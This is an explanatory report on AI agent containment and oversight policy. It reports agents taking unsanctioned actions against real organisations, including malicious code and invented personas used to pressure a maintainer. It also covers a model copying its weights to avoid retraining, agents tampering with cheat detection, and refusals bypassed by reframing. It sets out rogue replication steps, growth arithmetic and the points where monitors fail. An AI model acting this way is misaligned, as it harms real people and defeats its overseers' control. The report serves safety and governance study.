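OpenAI missed early signs. One of its teams had seen agents reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI also had not run its monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more strictly, restricted their network access and made monitoring mandatory for its more capable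 models. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left the connection open. In one run, the model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs.

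Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now also runs a classifier that blocks a suspicious call before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Before each evaluation, outside testers must verify that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that no access exists. This is a sensible change, because the instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas a model wrongly told that it has no access may treat real systems as part of the exercise.

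AISI, a government body, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It meant them to attack only a simulated network but did not tell them to leave real targets alone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms press reports that agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 test runs. In those ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

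These figures are not rates for ordinary use. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The ten runs also do not count as escapes, because the agents never broke out of AISI's sandbox.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, which supports human review, at least by someone who has reason to be suspicious. AISI staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

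### Misconfigured tests or outgrown containment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Industry critics quoted in the ABC News timeline likewise blame many of the year's incidents on companies' security lapses. If they are right, better-run tests should solve most of the problem.

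Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) presents the opposing view that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that better security controls alone will not be enough as agents improve. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot". Cotra used the same phrase on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one.

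The Anthropic and AISI cases are weak evidence of how strong containment is, because someone had left a way out open, by mistake in one case and on purpose in the other. OpenAI's case is much better evidence. Its agents got through a barrier that the company had tested, and they did so again within days after engineers had rebuilt part of it. But there were almost no other safeguards in place. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT product. The incident shows that isolation without monitoring can no longer contain models this capable. It is still uncertain whether isolation with good monitoring can. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems, though models had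 exploited several configuration mistakes.

Anthropic has also partly withdrawn its first explanation. By September it attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away signs that its targets are real, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since the misconfiguration let the models reach real systems and their own behaviour explains why most of them kept going.

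Monitoring can also fail. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour. This somewhat supports Salfeld-Nebgen's preference for checking actions, although OpenAI's experience suggests that reading the reasoning is often worthwhile too.

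According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 incidents involving the agents of major AI companies, including faked results, escapes from tests and actions that went against what users wanted. Without the total number of runs, this count doesn't show how common such behaviour is. METR wants outside investigators to have access to the models and their training data, so that explanations of these incidents no longer depend mainly on the companies that ran the tests.

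## Limits on access to computing power

Every AI agent needs computing power, or compute, to run, and more compute lets it work faster, for longer or in more copies. A limit on compute can mean three different things. A running budget limits how much compute one agent may use. An acquisition bar stops agents from obtaining more compute for themselves. A compute cap limits the total compute that anyone may use to train or run an AI system.

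| Limit | Who could enforce it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Running budget | The operator, through the harness or a cloud account | Stop runaway costs and endless loops |
| Acquisition bar | Cloud providers, and states that make them check customers | Keep agents off machines that nobody gave them |
| Compute cap | States, through data centres and chip makers | Prevent systems too powerful to control |

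### A running budget for one agent

Operators can most easily set a budget in tokens, because model companies charge by the token. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. With the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, a budget of five million tokens allows about

2 × 405 billion × 5 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A program outside the model adds up the tokens after each pass of the loop and stops calling the model at the limit. The weak points are the same as with money. Sub-agents need a shared counter, and the agent must not have permission to raise the limit or open a second account.

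A budget can be fairly tight without making an agent much less useful. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, it allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget until then. Tokens beyond the first five million improved the model's performance only modestly, so a five-million-token budget would have cut the maximum bill by more than 80% with little loss of ability.

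Limiting the number of tokens an agent can use while running is a poor safeguard against harm. If five million tokens are enough for most of an agent's useful work, they are also enough for most of the damage it could do, and some harmful actions, such as deleting a customer database, take far fewer.

### Agents that fund and copy themselves

A running budget also stops working once an agent leaves the operator's account. METR analysed this threat in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". METR defines it as AI systems being able to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut those resources down. Such a takeover of resources might go as follows:

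1. A model gets out of its developer's control, because someone steals it, someone releases it for download or the model copies itself out.
2. An agent running on that model earns money, honestly or through fraud.
3. It rents, buys or breaks into more machines.
4. It sets up copies of itself there, and the copies do the same.
5. The copies spread out and hide, so that shutting down one machine leaves the rest running.

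METR's 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents obtaining computing power on a large scale. According to the analysis, they would probably use shell companies to get past basic identity checks, or buy gaming graphics cards from shops.

The first step is not always necessary. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 METR framework that did not require an agent to take the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agent can copy only its harness and keep paying a company for the model, as Automaton does. The company can then stop every copy by closing the copies' accounts, if it can identify them. If each copy has its own weights, no model supplier can cut it off, so stopping the copies requires finding the machines they run on.

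### An illustration of growth, with invented figures

Suppose each copy of an agent earns $12 a day and costs $10 a day to run, and a new copy costs $20 to set up. A hundred copies earn $1,200, pay $1,000 in running costs and have $200 left, which buys ten more copies. The next day there are 110. In general:

copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 + (r − c)/k − d)

Here r is what a copy earns per day, c is what it costs to run, k is the cost of setting up a new one, and d is the share of copies that people shut down each day. With r = 12, c = 10, k = 20 and d = 0, the number of copies grows by 10% a day and doubles in a little over seven days. The original hundred would become about 1,700 after a month and more than 500,000 after three months. Long before that, so many agents offering the same services would probably run short of customers and push down their own earnings.

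If the cost of running each copy rises to $13 a day, a hundred copies earn only enough to keep 92 running. Without savings or a sponsor, their number shrinks by about 8% a day and halves in about nine days.

Each limit works on a different term:

| Term | Limit that changes it | Change in the example | Daily growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, r | Restrictions on agents' wallets, fraud checks | $12 falls to $10 | 0% |
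| Running cost, c | Cloud providers turn agents away, so they pay more elsewhere | $10 rises to $11 | 5% |
| Set-up cost, k | Identity checks on every new account | $20 rises to $220 | 0.9% |
| Share shut down, d | Monitoring, account closures | 0% rises to 10% | 0% |

A higher set-up cost can only slow the population's growth. Even if an agent had to spend $200 to get past each identity check, the population would still double about every 11 weeks. To make it shrink, somebody has to push earnings below running costs or remove copies faster than they appear.

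The example also assumes that all copies are alike. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, argues that competition would favour copies that earn more or hide better, so the population would get harder to stop over time. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models can evolve. Small models could, and selection improved them, but it also lowered their mutation rates. A language model can set its own rate to zero, which may halt its evolution. Hintze found that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching a new one. An agent that merely copies its files avoids that expense, so this result is reassuring about evolution but much less so about how many copies an agent could make.

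### Tests of separate skills

The best-known early test of self-replication is RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025. It splits replication into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new machines, and staying on those machines. Its 20 groups of tasks include buying time from a cloud provider and passing the "know your customer" checks that financial services use. On 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

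The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 of these tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep access to them.

These are scores for separate, simplified tasks, and a real agent would have to complete the whole series without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) used *SOCK*, a benchmark that also grades whether copies persist, and found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including models losing track of earlier information.

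Pan and colleagues tested the copying stage on its own. They gave an agent direct access to the target machine, and an open model with 32 billion parameters copied itself there in 70% of attempts. The test did not show whether an agent could get into a machine without being given access.

### A complete test in 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation Palisade Research tested the stages together. They gave each agent a single instruction to break into a particular server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. The server ran a web application with one deliberate flaw. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

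Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their companies' servers, so they installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model driving the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
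| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise in under a year is striking, particularly for Claude. Refusals lowered the totals considerably for some models, and GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. But refusals are a weak defence with open models, since users can train the models not to refuse. Air and colleagues also found that Qwen refused inconsistently, and that describing the task as a safety evaluation or a hacking contest could get around its refusals.

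The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread in a chain to machines in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each through a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in after the first instruction. A single chain does not show how often such copying would succeed. In a more controlled series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

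The targets were easy to break into. They had no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests, and each stored login details that a real web application would rarely expose. Air and colleagues also told the agents where to find the server. Outside the test, an agent would have to find a vulnerable machine with a powerful enough graphics chip, which they consider the main bottleneck. The test is therefore good evidence that models can do the copying, but much weaker evidence that they could spread across the internet.

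Developers' own rules give these results less weight than they once did. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a release. Air and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model. The model found real security flaws and escaped a sandbox, but the incident did not involve copying its weights.

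### Whether agents try it unprompted

An agent that can replicate itself may never try to unless instructed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which agents ran a working service on a cluster of servers while the workload grew, with no mention of replication. Air and colleagues cite a similar study by Zhang and others, in which more than half the models tried to copy themselves under such pressure. Starting more copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy traffic, so this result is probably less worrying than it sounds. An operator would still want to limit how many copies the agent may start.

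In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy out its weights, the model did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The researchers had set up the situation and the opportunity, so the figures do not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests up to 2025.

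### No confirmed case outside a test

There is no confirmed case of an AI agent paying its own costs and keeping itself running outside a test, despite efforts to stop it. In Automaton and similar projects, agents have rented servers, but either their income is undocumented or a human sponsor paid part of the bill. In October, after the year's incidents in test environments, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents had broken into systems and out of sandboxes, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

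Broader reviews reach similarly cautious conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says recent studies provide evidence about component skills, not evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which covers systems only up to mid-2025, rates the danger "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the danger is unlikely.

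METR's reassurance is also dated. In late 2025 it judged rogue replication very unlikely over the following six months if trends held, because OpenAI's models would still fail at least half the time on software tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours, and even success at that length would not be enough for rogue replication. At the time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 40 minutes half the time. If that length doubles every four months, the rate METR reported in early 2026, it passes 20 hours in about a year. Present models may therefore be close to or beyond the range that METR's argument covered. METR also noted that agents tend to do worse in messy real conditions than on tests, and this still applies.

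### Identity checks by cloud providers

If an agent needs to rent machines, one obvious way to stop it is through the cloud providers that rent them out. A provider can ask new customers for identity documents, find out who owns a company that opens an account, and refuse anyone it cannot identify. It can also require a responsible human for every account and close all of that person's accounts if one causes trouble.

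In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The identity checks stem from an executive order of January 2021, and the reporting requirement from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded.

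A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres using advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule aims to stop customers from avoiding chip restrictions by renting the chips in a third country. Providers will have to learn more about who is behind an account. But the rule applies according to where the customer's company or parent is based, whether or not software is running the account, so it does not target an agent that rents a single machine for an American owner.

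Even a strict identity check would miss several routes:

- **Stolen access.** An agent that breaks into a server or takes over someone's account never applies for one. Its running cost in the growth formula falls to almost nothing, so limits on its wallet lose much of their force too.
- **False fronts.** A person or shell company can open the account. Models could already pass simplified identity checks in some of AISI's tests.
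- **Small machines.** Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100, a data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues say it is small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card. Shops do not usually ask buyers of gaming computers what software they will run.
- **Downloadable models.** Once the weights are public, no model company can cut off the copies. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent even chose to download the weights from a public site instead of transferring them from its own machine.

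The checks still have some value despite these gaps. An A100 at those prices costs $24 to $48 a day, and a copy would have to earn that much before it could pay for another. Many agents would fail to do so, and refusing them credit or free trials would make it harder. An identity check also creates a record that helps investigators find related accounts.

Monitoring the machines would cover more of the routes to computing power, because a stolen server behaves much like a rented one. Air and colleagues list the signs of replication, including large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips and new programs for running models, but AI companies do all of this every day. Speed is also a problem, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. To stop a spreading agent, a provider would need automatic checks that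 can isolate a machine within minutes, and would have to accept that these checks sometimes interrupt honest customers.

### Aguirre's caps on training and running

The physicist Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He wants states to limit AI systems themselves, and his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes two caps. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or run an AI system faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

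The training cap is a quantity and the running cap is a speed, but they are linked. A system running at the maximum speed performs as many operations as the training cap allows in

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

A computer fast enough to reach the running cap could train a model up to the training cap in under four months.

Both caps are high. The training cap is about 26 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta reports using to train Llama 3.1. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the running cap equals about 100,000 of them working at full speed. That is enough to run a model the size of Llama 3.1 at around 120 million tokens a second.

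Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sets out how to count computation toward the cap. Aguirre would include every computation that could have changed the result, including those behind the training data and any other AI models involved. A small model trained on a larger model's output would inherit the larger model's total. Developers therefore couldn't get under the cap by building an illegal model and then training a smaller one to imitate it, which is called distillation. The same principle would apply to running models, so a million agents would count largely as one system if they read one another's messages and separately if they never communicated.

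The counting rules have gaps. The chain stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input. Models that a human tries and discards also do not count, so a company could train ten models just below the cap, keep the best and report only that one.

Aguirre suggests phasing in the caps in four stages:

1. The US government orders companies within its reach to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and urges other countries to do the same. It can lift the order if they refuse.
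2. Within about a year, developers must register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers build in controls, so that a tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The cluster's owner also reports its total use.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips agree on an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that stay out lose access to high-end hardware.
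4. The hardware reports directly to the agency as well as to its owner, and the caps become law in the member countries.

The remote permission would make the caps much stronger than an ordinary reporting duty, because chips stop working without it, while an owner who breaks a reporting rule may pay a fine later.

### Objections to the caps

Osogami's objection to compute thresholds applies here too: as methods improve, a fixed cap allows increasingly dangerous systems. Aguirre answers that the agency could lower the caps to compensate, or raise them if developers can guarantee safety. Lowering them would cause growing problems. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, holding ability constant would require lowering the training cap to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years, somewhat less than Meta used for Llama 3.1. A rule that at first covered a few giant companies would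 by then cover many more, and people would still have copies of models that were legal when they downloaded them.

Developers could also spread the work across many sites. The hardware controls are strictest for fast, tightly connected clusters of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A hundred sites just below that size could together approach the running cap without any of them triggering the extra checks. Aguirre's counting rule adds their work together wherever the machines are, but somebody has to report that the sites are working on the same model. Slow connections between sites make this kind of training harder, which helps enforcement, but a rule that relies on this difficulty will weaken as engineers get better at training across sites.

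Verification is the hardest part, because chips can count operations much more easily than they can show what the operations were for. To apply the counting rule, an inspector would need to know where the training data came from and which other models helped to make it. A cheating country could also stockpile old chips. Aguirre thinks software updates could add many of the controls to existing chips, but says that robust, long-term solutions need new hardware. But a site with 100,000 top chips needs a great deal of electricity and is difficult to hide, so an agency could find the largest violations even with imperfect chip controls.

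The caps would not stop small agents from copying themselves. The larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' test ran on two H100s, which provide about 1/500 of the computing power that would require remote permission and 1/50,000 of the running cap. Aguirre designed his caps for far more powerful systems, so a government worried about self-copying agents would need controls on rented and stolen machines as well.

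## Limits on agents that rewrite their own code

Caps on computing power also don't prevent an agent from improving by editing its own software. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite its harness many times while the model inside it stayed the same. The agent's score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. Someone who had tested and approved the first version would have known little about the last one.

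This is different from AI that builds new models. Here the agent is already at work, and it changes itself.

### What an agent can change

An agent can change itself at five layers. The table lists them from least to most far-reaching, using the café's purchasing agent as an example.

| Layer | Example of a change | How easily people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | Records that a wholesaler delivers late on Mondays | Easy to read, but the effect on later decisions is unclear |
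| Instructions | Replaces "choose the cheapest" with "choose the most reliable" | Easy to read, compare and reverse |
| Tools it writes | Saves a script that compares prices | A programmer can read and test it |
| Harness | Retries a failed order five times instead of once | Readable code, but one edit can affect every task |
| Model weights | Retrains the model on past orders | Only tests reveal what changed |

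The least far-reaching layer is not always the easiest to oversee. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, scores how hard each layer is to govern:

difficulty = speed of change × influence on other layers × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (visibility + 0.05)

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. For memory, Tallam's values give 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) ÷ (0.55 + 0.05) ≈ 0.61. An agent's written description of itself, which belongs with its instructions, scores only 0.02, because anyone can compare two versions and restore the old one. Weights score 0.90. The values are illustrative guesses, and Tallam does not score tools or the harness separately. But the point about memory is plausible, since a thousand harmless notes can together shift an agent's decisions in a way that no one could detect from any single note.

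### Where a rule should begin

Kaptein and colleagues define self-modification broadly, to include writing a new function, editing the agent's own prompt or creating a lasting tool. In their example, an agent bypasses the approved email tool by writing its own function for sending email. The danger is real, but coding agents routinely write functions, so requiring approval for each one would be unworkable.

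A better rule would start from whether the change outlasts the task. A script that the agent runs once and deletes leaves the agent as it was, and a gateway that holds the email password can still stop the script from sending email. A script that the agent saves will affect later tasks. Notes also outlast the task, so the requirements should vary by layer, with a log for notes, automatic tests for instructions and tools, and human approval for the harness. Retraining the weights in effect produces a new model, which needs a new assessment.

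However, an agent can get around limits on one layer by changing another. If new instructions need testing and new notes do not, the agent can write "always order from the same wholesaler" in its notes and get the same result. Tallam expects changes to shift towards the layers that people watch least, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests and borrowed the rest from evolution:

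1. **Archive.** The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. It stores every workable agent that follows.
2. **Choice of parent.** A program picks an agent to modify. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
3. **Proposal.** The parent reads the logs of its own test results and suggests one new feature.
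4. **Edit.** The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. **Tests.** The child tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best performers go on to 200 in total.
6. **Selection.** A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

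After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one benchmark, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20%. On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had started making several attempts and choosing the best. Keeping weaker agents helped, because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

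The SWE-bench figure probably overstates the system's ability, since the winner was chosen partly by its results on the same tasks. Transfer to other tasks is better evidence, and it was uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, but the agent that evolved on Polyglot improved only from 20% to 24.5% on SWE-bench.

The agents could not edit the model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They ran in sandboxes with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour. They did find cheating in a side experiment, where they asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, reports that some agents tampered with the detection method instead of fixing the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that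 such cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code. The researchers caught it because the archive recorded every edit, which is a good reason to keep both the tests and the log out of the agent's reach.

### Stronger successors in 2026

The original system had a fixed procedure for deciding what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let agents edit that procedure too, and they used this freedom to add a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. Improvement procedures that had evolved on reviewing papers and training simulated robots also worked on grading mathematics, where the original procedure produced almost no improvement. Some of this gain came simply from formatting answers correctly, because the starting agent had scored zero for not using the required format.

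Liu and colleagues improved the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failure at a time. Their system also compares an agent's results on several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, which makes it easier to tell a real weakness from bad luck.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) trained a simple formula to predict, before any testing, which edit would help. They measured the winning edits on tasks not used in the search and found much smaller gains.

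| System | Polyglot score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 50.8% | 93.3% |
| Darzi and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 65.2% |
| Darzi and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 22.0% | 28.4% |

The systems used different models, starting agents and samples of tasks, so the rows cannot be used to rank them. But the gain from self-editing varies greatly, so a regulator could not assume that it will be small.

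*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of the loop. Its system, AIDE², ran for eight days without human help. It proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven, each because it raised the score on data hidden from the agent being revised. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one.

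Cheating also fell, from 55% to 32% on a separate set of tasks, although nobody had selected for honesty. The human-built agent cheated 39% of the time. This is encouraging and suggests that hidden tests remove some of the reward for gaming a score. But an agent that cheats on about a third of its tasks should not approve its own edits.

The evidence that agents get better at improving themselves is weaker. In the main run, the human-built agent wrote the edits, and it used a stronger model than the agent it was revising did. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the new agents write the edits instead, they could not tell whether it did any better than the human-built agent.

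### Self-editing agents in public use

A milder form of self-editing is already in use outside the laboratory. One example is Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research. Noqta (2026) reports that in May the agent processed 224 billion tokens in one day through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and topped that service's daily ranking.

Hermes writes its own "skills", which are documents that explain how to do a type of task and can include scripts. Nous Research's *Skills System* states that the agent can modify or delete any skill. Users can choose to require approval before it saves a change. If a user connects a folder of skills shared with other AI tools, Hermes can edit those too unless the computer's file permissions prevent it.

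A background process archives skills unused for 90 days. A model can also merge and rewrite overlapping skills, but Nous Research leaves that feature off by default. Users can preview the process and "pin" skills to exempt them. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* also lists automatic snapshots for undoing damage to files.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a research system that rewrites its own tools during a task, as Automaton can.

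### Approval attaches to a version

Two people who install the same version of Hermes will have different agents a month later. This makes regulation difficult, because a safety approval, like Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate, normally covers only the version tested. AIDE² adopted seven new versions in eight days, far faster than an outside body could assess them. An agent that needed approval for every edit could hardly learn, but if edits needed no approval, the original one would soon no longer apply to the agent in use.

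Medical regulators have faced a slower form of this problem. Makers of medical devices in the United States normally need a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. As McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains, a predetermined change control plan lets them avoid this. The manufacturer files the plan with its application to sell the device. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should contain three things:

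- A description of the planned changes.
- The methods for developing, validating and introducing them.
- An assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours on lung scans. It might submit a plan to the FDA that allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make that change without a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the retrained software finds only 92%, the company cannot release it under the plan. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would change the device's purpose and require a new submission.

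The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The power to authorise the plans comes from a 2022 statute.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It must then repeat it after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that meets two conditions:

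- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43 adds an exemption for systems that keep learning. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation, along with the measures that keep the system compliant.

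The definition applies regardless of who made the change, so an agent's own edit could trigger a new assessment. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The Act does not specify who is responsible when an agent makes an unplanned edit that nobody requested.

Both schemes assume that the manufacturer knows roughly what will change. An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine invents features that nobody listed in advance. A plan for such an agent would have to describe the kinds of edits allowed and the tests they must pass, so it would be less specific than a promise to retrain on new scans.

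### A change plan for a purchasing agent

The café's agent is not a medical device and is probably not high-risk under the EU Act, so neither law would require a plan. The agent's developer could still write one, or a payment company could demand it. It might look like this:

| Part of the agent | What it may change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Facts about stock and suppliers | Automatic log |
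| Instructions | Preferences among approved suppliers | Automatic tests |
| Tools | Scripts for comparing prices and forecasting demand | Tests in a sandbox, no access to payment keys |
| Harness | Nothing directly, but it may propose edits | Tests and the developer's approval |
| Model weights | Nothing | A new assessment of the whole agent |
| Protected core | Nothing | Stored where the agent cannot write |

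The protected core contains the £2,000 budget, the £200 approval rule, the payment keys, the tests, the change log and the program that restores old versions. This core has to be outside the agent's own software, unlike the protection for Automaton's written rules, which is inside Automaton's software.

Suppose the agent notices that milk runs out on Saturdays and writes a script to forecast weekend demand:

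1. The agent makes the edit in a separate copy of itself while the old version keeps working.
2. A program outside the agent lists the files that changed and rejects the edit if any belong to the core.
3. The program runs both versions on past orders and on test cases that the agent has never seen. These include a supplier's page with a planted instruction and an order for £201.
4. If the new version breaks no rule and orders at least as well, it takes over for a week with a budget of £100.
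5. If spending or waste rises sharply, the program restores the old version.

The café owner does not have to approve this script. Before the agent could edit its harness, someone at the developer would have to read the code, because the owner probably could not judge it.

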